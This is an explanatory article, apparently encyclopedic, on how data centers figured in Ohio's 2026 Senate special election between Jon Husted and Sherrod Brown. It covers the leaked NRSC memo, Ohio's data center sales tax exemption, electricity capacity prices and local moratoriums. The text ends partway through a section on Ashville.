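# Data centers in the 2026 Ohio Senate race and the leaked Republican memo

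## The Senate race and its two candidates

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of U.S. Senate Republicans, warned leading AI companies in a private memo that public hostility to data centers was wrecking the party's chances of keeping a Senate seat in Ohio. On 3 November Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, lost the seat to the Democrat Sherrod Brown by about five percentage points.

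*GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) made the memo public the day after its date. By then, Brown had spent millions of dollars on summer advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The committee named a cause in August and Husted lost in November. That sequence is suggestive but doesn't settle why he lost, because he was also running in a bad year for Republicans, against probably the best-known Democrat in the state.

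### Why Ohio voted in 2026

JD Vance won the seat in 2022 for a six-year term ending in January 2029, and resigned in January 2025 to become vice president. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Filling vacancy in United States Senate*, the governor appoints a replacement, who serves until the 15 December after the next regular state election held more than 180 days after the vacancy. Voters choose someone to finish the term at that election, unless the term has a year or less left. Ohio holds regular state elections in even-numbered years, so the special election fell on 3 November 2026.

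Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, appointed Husted, his lieutenant governor, to the seat in January 2025. Husted had to win in 2026 to keep the seat and again in 2028 to get a full term (Marietta Times, *Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). Senator-elect Brown must now win in 2028 to get a full term. He can't take office before Husted's appointment runs out on 15 December, and the Senate has to be in session to swear him in. Brown told supporters in *Answering your questions* (2026) that he will wait until 3 January if the Senate has already adjourned.

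Republicans went into the election with 53 seats and Democrats with 47, including two independents who side with the Democrats. Democrats needed a net gain of four, because a gain of three would have produced a 50–50 tie that Vance, as vice president, could have broken for the Republicans (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). After the May primaries, CBS News' *Ohio Senate race set between Jon Husted, Sherrod Brown* counted Ohio among a handful of seats that Democrats had a chance of taking, on a narrow path to a majority. In August, a Republican strategist could reasonably have thought that control of the Senate depended on the state. Democrats ended up gaining nine seats, enough for a majority without Ohio, and PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) credits their majority to voters' frustration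 with President Donald Trump.

Ohio should have been safe for Husted, given its recent elections. Barack Obama carried the state twice, but Trump won it by about 8 points in both 2016 and 2020, and by 11.2 points in 2024. Going into 2026, Republicans held every statewide office, both U.S. Senate seats and large majorities in both chambers of the state legislature.

The race was nonetheless close, even before the summer's advertising. In April, the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates how competitive elections are, moved it from leaning Republican to a toss-up, according to Lotz (2026), in *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win*. CBS News, in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026), attributed Trump's fall in standing to the war with Iran and the high cost of fuel and living. David Niven, a political scientist at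 the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that Trump's lost popularity was "the biggest factor right now". Any account that attributes much of the result to data centers also has to consider Trump's unpopularity and how close the race already was.

Total advertising in the race passed $500 million, according to a *Columbus Dispatch* figure that Stevenson cites, making it one of the most expensive Senate races in the country. By mid-October Brown's campaign had raised about $68 million and Husted's about $20 million. Outside groups more than made up the difference, spending over $200 million for Husted and $97 million for Brown.

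### Husted and Brown

Husted had spent his career in state government. He was speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, then a state senator, then secretary of state, the official who oversees elections. From 2019 to 2025 he was lieutenant governor under DeWine. An Ohio lieutenant governor mostly does what the governor assigns, and DeWine assigned Husted technology and economic development. In that role he courted companies that wanted to build in Ohio and backed state tax breaks for data centers. He had won statewide office four times, twice as secretary of state and twice as DeWine's running mate, but had never run for the U.S. Senate. No Republican challenged him in the primary of 5 May 2026.

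Brown, who was 73 on election day, had served in the Ohio House and as secretary of state a generation before Husted, and then in the US House of Representatives. In 2006 he won a Senate seat by beating the Republican incumbent, Mike DeWine, who later appointed Husted. Brown served three terms, from 2007 to 2025, and became known for his focus on labor unions, manufacturing and what he called the "dignity of work".

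Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, a Republican, in 2024 by 3.6 points, 46.5 percent to 50.1. Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, lost Ohio by 11.2 points, and Democrats took the difference as evidence that Brown could still win there when other Democrats couldn't. He announced his return in August 2025 and took 89 percent of the vote in the Democratic primary. The November ballot also includes two minor candidates, the Libertarian Bill Redpath and the independent Greg Levy.

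The labels "incumbent" and "challenger" are a little misleading in this race. Husted held the office by appointment, while Brown had held one of Ohio's two Senate seats for eighteen years. In September 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that a quarter of likely voters wrongly believed Brown was the sitting senator. An appointee whom many voters had never thought of as their senator is easier for an opponent to define, and Brown chose to define Husted by data centers.

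The building trades unions, whose members build data centers, split between Brown and Husted. The electricians', carpenters' and plumbers' unions endorsed Brown. Husted won over construction trades councils in Cleveland and northwest Ohio, along with locals of the boilermakers and of the operating engineers, who run heavy machinery. Unions endorse for many reasons, so these choices don't by themselves measure their views on data centers.

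### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus of buildings that houses computer servers. The servers store files, run websites and other online services, and train and operate AI systems. They run day and night, and nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat, so a data center also needs a large cooling system. Some designs cool by evaporating water, which can consume a lot of it. Others recirculate water in a closed loop, which consumes little water but usually takes more electricity.

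The industry measures the size of a data center by the power it can draw, in megawatts, or in gigawatts for the largest (one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. A town of 10,000 people has perhaps 4,000 homes, which together draw about five megawatts. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses as much power as 80,000 homes, or twenty such towns. One gigawatt would power more than 800,000 homes, about one in six Ohio households.

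These comparisons count only homes, not a town's shops, schools and factories. They also assume that a campus runs at full capacity. A campus may take years to reach the capacity its developer announces, and some projects never get built, so adding up announcements overstates future demand on the grid. Still, a single project can use far more power than anything else on a rural electricity network.

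Building a large data center takes hundreds of workers, or thousands on the biggest sites, for a year or several years. Electricians and pipefitters do much of the work because so much of the building is wiring and cooling. Once it opens, a typical large building needs only dozens of permanent staff, mostly technicians, security guards and maintenance workers, and a big campus may need a few hundred. A factory on the same land would usually employ many more. Supporters and opponents at a township meeting can therefore both be accurate about jobs, since supporters are counting the construction years and opponents the decades after.

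The United States had more than 4,000 data centers in operation by August 2026, Isenstadt reported, and developers had proposed or started over 3,000 more. Residents who protested against data centers objected to their electricity and water use, their effect on utility bills, their size and how few people they employ. Some also saw them as a local target for a wider worry that AI would take their jobs. The issue had "barely registered with candidates" in 2025, according to *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026).

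### Who decides about data centers in Ohio

No single office in Ohio approves a data center, so who allowed one depends on which part of the project a voter means.

Local governments decide how land can be used. Cities and villages write the zoning rules inside their boundaries, and townships or counties may do so outside them, though some rural townships have no zoning. A local government can rezone farmland for industry, refuse to rezone it, or pass a moratorium that temporarily halts approvals of new data centers. A city can also annex township land that a developer wants. This moves the decision to the city council, and neighbors who still live in the township may be unable to vote for its members.

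Tax breaks for data centers come mainly from the state. The legislature exempted the equipment and construction materials of qualifying data centers from sales tax, and a state board, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, grants the exemption to individual companies. Local governments, which answer to different voters, can also reduce the property tax on a new building, so a company may get both tax breaks for the same site.

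The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, whose five members the governor appoints, approves the tariffs of the state's investor-owned electric utilities. These tariffs are schedules of prices and conditions for electricity service, not the import duties that Brown also campaigned against. The commission can use them to decide, for example, how much a data center must pay toward the lines and substations that a utility builds to serve it, and therefore how much is left for other customers to pay.

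A regional market, not the commission, sets the wholesale price of power for Ohio's utilities. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states, runs that market. It also holds a capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in a future year, and customers ultimately cover the cost. Because the market is shared, new data centers in Virginia can raise a household's bill in Ohio, and turning a project away doesn't exempt an Ohio township from the price. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates PJM, and neither Ohio's governor nor its legislature can order PJM to change its rules.

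A US senator has no formal vote in any of these decisions. The Senate confirms the members of the federal energy commission, and Congress can rewrite the laws that govern it, but a senator can't rezone land in Ohio or grant a company a sales tax exemption. If Husted bore personal responsibility for Ohio's data centers, most of it had to come from his years as lieutenant governor. Brown was running for an office that would give him little direct power to stop a data center.

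### What the NRSC does

The NRSC is the campaign committee of Senate Republicans and is chaired by a sitting senator. It recruits candidates, advises their campaigns, commissions polls, raises money and pays for advertising. The Democratic equivalent is the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee. Neither committee makes policy, and the NRSC had no authority over the companies it wrote to in August.

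The NRSC did have reasons to want AI companies' help. Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to a party committee, although executives can donate personally and employees can give through a company's political action committee. A corporation may, however, buy its own advertising or give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate that spending with a candidate. AI companies could therefore help Husted considerably by making data centers less unpopular in Ohio, without giving the NRSC any money.

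The committee's warning is some evidence that data centers were hurting Husted, because the committee had access to private polling and a strong reason to study what was hurting its candidate. But it also wanted rich companies to act, which gave it a reason to make the memo alarming. Blaming data centers also let a Republican committee avoid blaming a Republican president, the other leading explanation for Husted's trouble.

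## Ohio's tax break, building boom and electricity costs up to 2025

Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers was more than a decade old when Brown and Husted argued over it. For most of that time it cost the state little and drew little attention. Its cost nearly tripled in a single year, to $1.6 billion in 2025, as household electricity bills also rose. Both candidates had welcomed data centers in earlier years, but only Husted had served in a state administration that granted the tax breaks.

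### How the sales tax exemption works

The legislature passed the exemption in 2011, according to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. Lydia Mihalik, director of the Ohio Department of Development, instead credited the 2013 state budget in testimony to legislators (Mihalik, 2026). The earlier date fits better with *Expanded Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption in House Bill 59*, a 2013 client note from the law firm Vorys, which describes that year's budget as widening an existing exemption.

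Under the original rules, a company had to invest at least $100 million and keep an annual payroll of at least $5 million at the data center to qualify. The 2013 budget cut the payroll requirement to $1.5 million. It also let several companies in one building combine their investment and payroll, and it made landlords who lease data centers to other businesses eligible.

The 2017 budget revised the exemption again, as the accounting firm Plante Moran (2017) noted. It kept the $100 million threshold but gave some companies longer to reach it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2013) had given every project three consecutive years. The version that took effect in September 2017, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2017), gave projects begun in 2013 six years and projects begun in 2014 four, but kept the limit at three years for projects begun later.

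The same thresholds apply today. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2025), the $1.5 million payroll requirement starts in the third year of an agreement. About 20 people earning $75,000 each would meet it, so a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars and still qualify with very few employees.

A company that meets the thresholds must still apply to the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, which can grant the exemption only if it finds, among other things, that the exemption is "a major factor" in the company's decision to go ahead. Outsiders can't easily check that finding because the financial statements applicants submit aren't public records.

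The exemption covers servers, cooling systems, construction materials and the equipment that supplies the site with electricity, along with charges for delivery, installation and repair. The Ohio Administrative Code excludes items that are merely located in the building, such as office furniture, exercise equipment and payroll software. Because equipment that generates electricity counts, a private gas plant on a data center campus can qualify. Signal Ohio, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that developers had sought permits for six such plants, and that the exemption could save the owner of each one millions of dollars in sales tax.

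The law sets no maximum term. Mihalik told legislators that early agreements often waived all of the tax for up to 40 years, while recent ones have generally waived half of it for 10 to 15 years. Amazon, Meta and Google have the longest terms. Their exemptions apply to any facility they build in Ohio until at least 2055 for Amazon, 2056 for Meta and 2058 for Google, according to contract documents described in WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

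Ohio's sales tax rate is 5.75 percent, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers would normally owe the state $57.5 million. With a full exemption it owes nothing, and with a 50 percent exemption it owes $28.75 million. The exemption also covers county and transit sales taxes, which added about another 28 percent to what companies saved in 2025. Servers wear out or become outdated within several years, and replacements are exempt for as long as the agreement lasts, so a 40-year agreement could cover several generations of equipment in the same building.

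### What it cost

Legislators rely on the state tax department's estimates of what each tax break costs when they write a budget. The Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report*, published in November 2024, estimated that the data center exemption would cost about $136 million in fiscal year 2025 and grow by roughly 4 percent a year. The department later disclosed that the state had waived $1.57 billion in 2025, more than eleven times the estimate.

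| Year | State estimate | State sales tax waived | Local sales tax waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | $4.4 million | – |
| 2024 | $130.4 million | $554.9 million | $166.8 million |
| 2025 | $135.8 million | $1,568.7 million | $446 million |

The 2016 figure and the state totals come from CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*, and the local figure for 2025 comes from Signal Ohio (2026). Companies saved about $2 billion in combined state and local taxes in 2025. The department won't release actual costs for the years before 2024 because fewer than ten companies claimed the exemption then, and the totals might reveal what one of them bought.

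The estimates and the actual costs aren't perfectly comparable. The estimates are for fiscal years, which run from July to June, and include only money that would have gone into the state's general fund. The actual costs were published without specifying whether they were for fiscal or calendar years. But even the 2024 cost was four times the estimate for either year, so the department clearly hadn't anticipated the boom.

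A spokeswoman for the department said it had used the best data and growth forecasts available at the time. Past claims were a poor guide because the exemption has no cap and a few very large companies account for much of it. When one of them fills a campus with AI servers, the state's cost rises without a new vote.

Estimates for individual agreements also grew. Sivaraman reports early estimates of $81 million in state incentives for Amazon in 2014, $37 million for Meta in 2017 and $43.5 million for Google in 2019. By 2026 the state's list valued the exemptions at $600 million for each of the three, and at $2.3 billion for all 18 companies with agreements, according to Signal Ohio. Officials warned that the final cost could be "significantly higher". It almost certainly will be, since the state waived $2.1 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone and the largest agreements have about thirty years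 left.

News 5 Cleveland, a television station, used the tax break's 2025 cost to estimate how much companies had bought. At a tax rate of 5.75 percent, $1.57 billion in waived tax implies at least $27.2 billion of equipment and materials. The true figure is higher because some companies still pay part of the tax. By 2025 the exemption was Ohio's second-largest sales tax break, behind one for manufacturers worth about $2.5 billion a year.

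### The industry's case

Supporters of the exemption say Ohio gets more back than it gives up. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Signal Ohio that data centers added $11.4 billion to the state's economic output in 2024, supported more than 106,000 jobs and paid over $1.1 billion in state and local taxes. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which also favors keeping the exemption, put output much lower, at $3.7 billion including indirect effects, and counted $2.5 billion in public subsidies between 2017 and 2024.

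Estimates like these depend heavily on what the economists include. "Supported" jobs usually means construction workers and suppliers, and often restaurant staff and others whose jobs depend on those workers' spending. Far fewer people work in the data centers themselves. Amazon promised 1,058 jobs in return for its exemption, but the other facilities on the state's list promised an average of about 30 each.

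Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in central Ohio, estimated in May 2026 that data centers provided at least 40 percent of its members' working hours.

In 2024 the data center industry paid $1.1 billion in state and local taxes, more than the $722 million in sales tax that it avoided. In 2025 it avoided about $2 billion, so its tax payments would have had to nearly double to match that.

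Governor DeWine has defended the exemption by pointing to roughly $37 billion of data center investment in 2024 and 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Dividing the state tax waived in those two years by the 5.75 percent rate gives almost exactly the same number. If the $37 billion was calculated this way, it measures what companies bought. Much of that money presumably went to chips and servers made outside Ohio, and so helped the state's economy less than the same amount spent on Ohio goods and labor would have.

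It is harder to tell how much of this Ohio would have had without the exemption. Supporters note that more than 35 other states offer similar exemptions and argue that developers would go there instead. Critics answer that the industry is growing so fast that it would keep building in Ohio regardless. Consultants for the chamber, which wants to keep the exemption, estimated that ending it would reduce data center investment by about 35 percent over five years. That would be a serious loss for construction workers, but it also implies that about two-thirds of the investment would have come anyway. The state gives up sales tax on that share without gaining any extra investment.

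### The 2025 vote and DeWine's veto

Two state senators, Democrat Kent Smith and Republican Bill Blessing, had been trying to repeal the exemption since December 2024, according to the Ohio Senate. In 2025 the Republican majority took up the idea in House Bill 96, the two-year state budget, partly to help pay for an income tax cut. Business groups objected in *Restore Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* (2025), a letter to the Senate president dated 5 June, warning that an "abrupt end" would make it harder for Ohio to attract very large investments.

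The legislature passed the budget with the repeal in it. Because legislators voted on the whole budget, the result doesn't show how many would have ended the exemption in a separate vote. They also didn't know what the exemption cost, since they were working from the estimate of about $136 million.

The repeal would have stopped the Tax Credit Authority from making new agreements from 1 October 2025. DeWine vetoed it. He argued, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025), that Ohio was competing with other states for technology jobs and investment, that the authority could already turn applicants down, and that data centers had brought billions of dollars in construction work. He also told WLIO, a television station in Lima, that data centers strengthen the tax base of local schools. Local tax breaks can delay that benefit for years. All 17 data centers in New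 Albany, the Columbus suburb where the boom began, received property tax reductions of 65 to 100 percent for 15 years.

Donaldson (2025) noted in *Following DeWine's veto, sales tax break for Ohio data centers survives* that legislators could still override the veto. An override takes three-fifths of each chamber, or 60 votes in the House. Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, wanted to override it but acknowledged in June 2026 that he didn't have the votes. By then DeWine himself had paused new exemptions, after the tax break's 2025 cost became public.

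The veto probably cost Ohio much less than $1.6 billion a year. Policy Matters Ohio, a think tank that opposes the exemption, points out in *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026) that the repeal would have left existing agreements alone. The state had made its most expensive agreements years before, and Amazon, Meta and Google could have kept building tax-free for three decades. Smith later claimed that an earlier repeal would have saved Ohioans $1.5 billion, which could be true only if nearly all of the 2025 purchases had come under new agreements.

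### What Husted and Brown did at the time

Husted was secretary of state when the legislature created the exemption, so he had no vote on it. Smith attributes the 40-year agreements with Amazon, Meta and Google to the administration of John Kasich, DeWine's predecessor, which ended in January 2019. The expiry dates are consistent with this, since a 40-year term ending in 2058 would have begun in about 2018. By this account, the state had agreed to its three largest exemptions before Husted became lieutenant governor.

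Husted nevertheless promoted the data center projects that followed. Google announced its first large Ohio data center, a $600 million project in New Albany, a month after he took office, and Husted said it strengthened the case that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". In June 2023 he publicized a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon in a press release that mentioned AI as a use for the new computing power. A year later he welcomed another $2.3 billion from Google and called data centers "essential to our digital lives".

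Sivaraman found that Husted also supported the tax breaks, including tens of millions of dollars for individual projects. In 2025, after becoming a US senator, he told Signal Ohio that a state needed this kind of investment to lead in technology. He changed his position on new exemptions only in the summer of 2026.

Husted didn't create the exemption, and the administration he served in gave later applicants less generous terms. But for six years he was a leading public advocate of data centers in a government that kept approving exemptions for them. It would be fair to hold him partly responsible for the boom, but much less so for the whole $1.6 billion.

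Brown's record on data centers is shorter and entirely supportive. In 2010, during his first Senate term, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release welcoming Amazon's cloud computing business to New Albany. Sivaraman found no other public statement about data centers from Brown's 32 years in Congress.

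Amazon had already won its state tax incentives when Brown praised its investment, and there's no sign that he objected to them. That makes his later attacks on "sweetheart" deals a little awkward. But the two candidates' records aren't equal, because Brown neither negotiated with the companies nor promoted them for years as part of his job. In 2015 the cost to Ohio was tiny, and few politicians of either party saw anything to oppose. WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* describes both men as having changed their positions on an issue that had been uncontroversial for years.

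### How many data centers Ohio has

Ohio had about 200 data centers operating at the end of 2025 and around 100 more planned or under construction, according to an analysis cited in Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance*. More than half of the existing ones were in the Columbus area. In an August 2026 interview, Brown spoke of "230 or 240 new data centers".

Totals between 200 and 240 can all be reasonable, because nobody has to register a building as a data center and each list has its own rules. A campus of five buildings may be counted once or five times. Some lists include the small server rooms that hospitals, banks and telephone companies run for themselves, and others include sites still under construction. A list compiled in August will also be longer than one from the previous December. But Brown's use of "new" is hard to defend, since any total that high must include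 many data centers that opened before the boom, and some that opened before Husted was lieutenant governor.

Ohio's national rank varies from fourth to sixth for the same reasons. Virginia and Texas are well ahead, but several states behind them have similar totals, so a difference of a few dozen data centers can move Ohio a couple of places.

These counts are a poor measure of electricity use, because a server room that draws one megawatt and a campus that draws 500 each add one to the total. The 10-gigawatt project planned at Piketon, in southern Ohio, would also count as one, though it could draw as much power as 100 data centers of 100 megawatts each.

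### How data centers can raise other people's bills

The average Ohio household's electricity bill rose from an annual rate of about $1,070 in October 2019 to about $1,734 in January 2026, a 62 percent increase before adjusting for inflation. These figures come from *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike* (Abernethy, 2026), a fact-check of Brown's claim about a 2019 law that subsidized power plants. Experts told Abernethy that the main causes were growing demand from data centers, higher prices in power auctions and the cost of natural gas, which war had pushed up.

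Data centers contribute to the auction prices through PJM's capacity market. PJM forecasts its region's peak demand for a future year and adds a safety margin. Power plant owners offer to have their plants available that year at a certain price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and it pays every accepted plant the price of the last one it needed.

If the forecast includes more data centers, PJM has to accept more expensive offers. The higher price applies to all the capacity it buys, including capacity for households whose demand hasn't changed. Because PJM buys ahead based on forecasts, customers can start paying for a data center's expected demand before it opens.

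PJM states the price in dollars per megawatt per day. A household whose demand peaks at 2 kilowatts needs 0.002 megawatts of capacity, so its yearly cost is the price times 0.002 times 365. The prices below applied in most of PJM's region.

| Year beginning | Price per megawatt per day | Yearly cost for a 2-kilowatt household |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $28.92 | $21 |
| June 2025 | $269.92 | $197 |
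| June 2026 | $329.17 | $240 |
| June 2027 | $333.44 | $243 |

The household's capacity cost rose by about $176 a year in June 2025, or nearly $15 a month. At the new price, capacity would make up about a ninth of the average Ohio bill. Capacity prices for 2026 and 2027 would have been even higher without a temporary cap.

Actual bills don't follow these sums exactly. Ohio's utilities buy power for most households in separate auctions, some well in advance, so a change in the capacity price reaches customers gradually. Data centers were one of several causes of the jump in that price. Old power plants had also closed, and PJM had become stricter about how much each remaining plant could be relied on to deliver. The shortage has persisted as demand has grown. In the latest auction that Sivaraman describes, PJM fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what it needed.

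Building local grid equipment can also raise bills. A utility has to plan and pay for a large data center's lines and substations years ahead, and it usually recovers the money from all its customers. If the data center opens on time and uses as much power as its owner promised, its payments can cover the cost and may lower other customers' share of the existing grid. If it opens late, uses half as much power or never gets built, the other customers pay for equipment they didn't need.

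Utilities therefore have to judge which requests are serious, and developers have an incentive to ask for more than they will use or to ask in several places at once. Sean Brennan, a Democratic legislator, warned in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Brennan Urges Honest Accounting of Data Center Growth* (2026) that inflated forecasts lead to overspending on the grid, which households and small businesses then pay for. Molly Bryden of Policy Matters Ohio told Abernethy that some rate increases the state approved in cases where utilities had cited data center growth could add $10 a month to bills in the coming years.

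AEP Ohio, the utility that serves much of the Columbus area, proposed making data centers carry more of that risk. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff for them in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Developers also have to show that they can afford the project, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

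These terms make it expensive to reserve power for a data center that may never be built. After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that data center requests in its area had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The drop suggests many of the earlier requests were never firm plans, although some developers may have gone to places with easier terms.

The tariff protects customers mainly from the cost of unneeded lines and substations. It has little effect on capacity prices, although fewer speculative requests should make the demand forecast more realistic. It applies only to AEP Ohio, so households served by the state's other utilities don't have the same protection. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court.

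## Local and state fights over data centers, late 2025 to October 2026

In September 2025 the trustees of Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, passed a moratorium on new data centers, the first in Ohio according to Signal Ohio. Amazon already ran two large data centers there, and residents complained about a persistent "industrial buzz" (Baram 2026). The township's police and firefighters covered the buildings, but Amazon would pay no property tax on them for years because the county had approved a ten-year tax break. Officials elsewhere who were considering a moratorium were soon asking Wezlynn Davis, a Republican trustee, about it.

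By March 2026 at least 18 communities had passed or were considering a moratorium, according to WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers*. By mid-September the *Ohio Capital Journal*, a news site, counted more than 125 moratoriums in force, and Rogelberg (2026) still used that number on election night in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The March count included places that were only considering a pause, so the number in force had grown more than sevenfold.

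Ohio has over 2,200 townships, cities and villages, so roughly one in eighteen had a moratorium. Some passed one before a developer had filed any plans. In July a New York company asked what rules applied to 300 acres near Athens, in the southeast. The Athens County Independent's *Appalachian Ohio a target for data centers* reports that residents packed two public meetings on 28 July, and that by 4 August the township, the city and the county had each passed a moratorium. The number of moratoriums is therefore a better measure of how far concern had spread than of how many projects were stopped.

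### What a moratorium can and can't do

Moratoriums lasted six months in Butler County and a year in Athens Township. Officials are supposed to use the time to write permanent rules. Vienna Township, in northeast Ohio, considered limits on noise and on the power a data center could draw. South Bloomfield, a village south of Columbus that no developer had approached, abolished its industrial zoning.

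A moratorium covers only approvals that the local government controls. WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* reports that the commissioners voted for theirs unanimously, but that it applied in only six townships because the county runs zoning only there. It did not affect a data center already under way in the county's city of Trenton. Jerome Township approved data center permits after its moratorium began. Several projects were pending there at the time, and a pause on new projects doesn't necessarily stop pending ones.

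In November 2025, the council of Lordstown, a village near Youngstown, banned data centers outright in response to a $3.6 billion proposal. The developer sued, and in December the council replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium. Small governments can't easily afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions at stake, which is probably one reason so many chose moratoriums over bans.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that a moratorium makes a community seem an unpredictable place to build and drives away future investment, though many of the residents who asked for a moratorium would have welcomed that outcome.

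Much of southeast Ohio has no zoning, so a developer there may need no local permission. A township can adopt zoning, but it has to prepare a plan, usually with a paid lawyer or consultant, and win a public vote. Projects that start before then may be exempt. Many rural residents dislike both zoning and the prospect of a data center next door because they don't want outsiders deciding what happens to their land. WOUB's *In Ohio’s rural areas, zoning is sometimes a four letter word* describes a March meeting of more than 200 people in Jackson County where trustees warned that rules on data centers could lead to rules on mowing the lawn.

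County commissioners in these places can influence developers mainly by offering or refusing property tax breaks. Guernsey County's commissioners announced that they wouldn't offer any. Washington County commissioner Charlie Schilling doubted that refusing them would stop a developer.

Secrecy made the arguments worse. Developers commonly bought land through companies with unfamiliar names and asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Officials in Adams, Brown, Pike, Scioto and Washington counties signed them. Diorio told WOUB that companies need to hide their plans from competitors and that such agreements are common in economic development. That motive is reasonable, but because of the secrecy, residents often heard about a project only after the company had its land.

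### Adams County and the Stuart site

One of these projects is in Adams County, an Ohio River county of fewer than 30,000 people, near the site of the Stuart coal plant, which closed in 2018. Old power plant sites attract data centers because the heavy transmission equipment is still there. Buck Canyon Properties bought 1,016 acres in Sprigg Township in 2024 and later sought a wetland permit for 12 buildings. Emails obtained by the Athens County Independent show Amazon discussing a data center with county officials. AES Ohio, the local utility, indicated in a 2026 filing that a data center near its Stuart substation could draw 1,300 megawatts by 2032, enough to power about a million homes.

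Danielle Kinhalt, an Adams County resident, said local officials told her group they knew nothing, while people were visibly inspecting the property. She worried about land and water, and expected about 50 permanent jobs in exchange for a huge tax break. Nikki Gerber, who runs an outdoor tourism business, feared for the county's air, water and wildlife. Ben Murray, a researcher at an environmental group that opposes data centers, arrived in February 2026 to build a house on his great-grandmother's farmland and learned that a data center was planned two miles away. He describes this in Food & Water Watch's *Inside the Fight to Stop a Data Center in Ohio* (2026).

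County officials had good reason to want the project because the coal plant had been one of the county's largest employers and taxpayers. The county promised at least 500 long-term jobs on a web page, but the commissioners acknowledged that they had no formal commitment. A consultant's invoice suggests that they considered waiving all property tax for 30 years.

Work on the site began in March 2026, and the developer expected to finish in 2029. In August the commissioners still described their talks with Amazon as preliminary. Two townships had started to adopt zoning, possibly too late to affect a project already under construction.

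### The 25-megawatt amendment

After failing to persuade the county, the Adams residents joined others from neighboring Brown County and proposed to change the state constitution. Two lawyers, Nick Owens and Austin Baurichter, drafted an amendment that would ban new data centers with a peak monthly load above 25 megawatts, which is enough for about 20,000 homes. The limit applied to a data center's peak draw, not its monthly total, although news reports often gave it as 25 megawatts "a month". The amendment would still allow small server buildings but would block nearly all the large campuses that companies were planning in Ohio.

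The Ohio Ballot Board unanimously cleared the proposal as a single amendment on 2 April, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures the group needed. The group still had to collect about 413,000 valid signatures from at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties by 1 July, or about 4,600 a day, using only volunteer circulators.

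The organizers gathered tens of thousands of signatures but concluded that they would fall short, according to the Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse*, so the amendment did not reach the 2026 ballot. They hadn't expected to qualify in one summer, Salon (2026) reported, and they set a new target of November 2027. *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) reported that they were still collecting signatures in October. Missing the deadline isn't good evidence that voters opposed the ban, because successful statewide petitions in Ohio usually depend on paid circulators.

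The industry warned that the amendment would put Ohio at a serious competitive disadvantage. Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members compete with data centers for electricity, said Ohio shouldn't "slam the door" on technology investment but added that there were reasons for the frustration. In September the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed a moratorium and proposed making data centers cover all the costs they impose on taxpayers. One weakness of a fixed size limit is that it treats a campus with its own power supply the same as one that raises everybody's bills. If the limit proved too strict, legislators couldn't loosen it without another statewide vote.

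Organizers turned to local ballots, where they needed far fewer signatures. In Trenton, residents petitioned for a ban with the same 25-megawatt limit and gathered 336 valid signatures. The city demanded 820, a tenth of its registered voters. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the constitution required signatures from only a tenth of the people who had voted in the last city election, as Hall (2026), a lawyer at Ohio State University, explains. That election had 1,277 voters, so 128 signatures would have been enough.

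### Ashville and the Ohio Supreme Court

Baurichter also represented residents of Ashville, a village of about 4,500 people south of Columbus, in the most important court case of the year. EdgeConneX wanted to build two data center buildings there and a gas plant to power them. In late 2025 it had outlined 18 buildings on 680 acres, with a 200-megawatt plant. By March 2026 the planned site had shrunk to 195 acres, but the planned power plant had grown to 800 megawatts.

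The village council considered a $102 million offer from the company, or more than $22,000 per resident, according to Scioto Post's *Ashville at a Crossroads* (2026). It included up to $35 million for sewer and water works that environmental regulators had ordered, and $64 million for the local schools. Bert Cline, the village administrator, warned that without the company's money, water bills could rise by nearly $125 a month. Opponents wore red to meetings and objected to the gas plant, the noise and the loss of the village's rural character.

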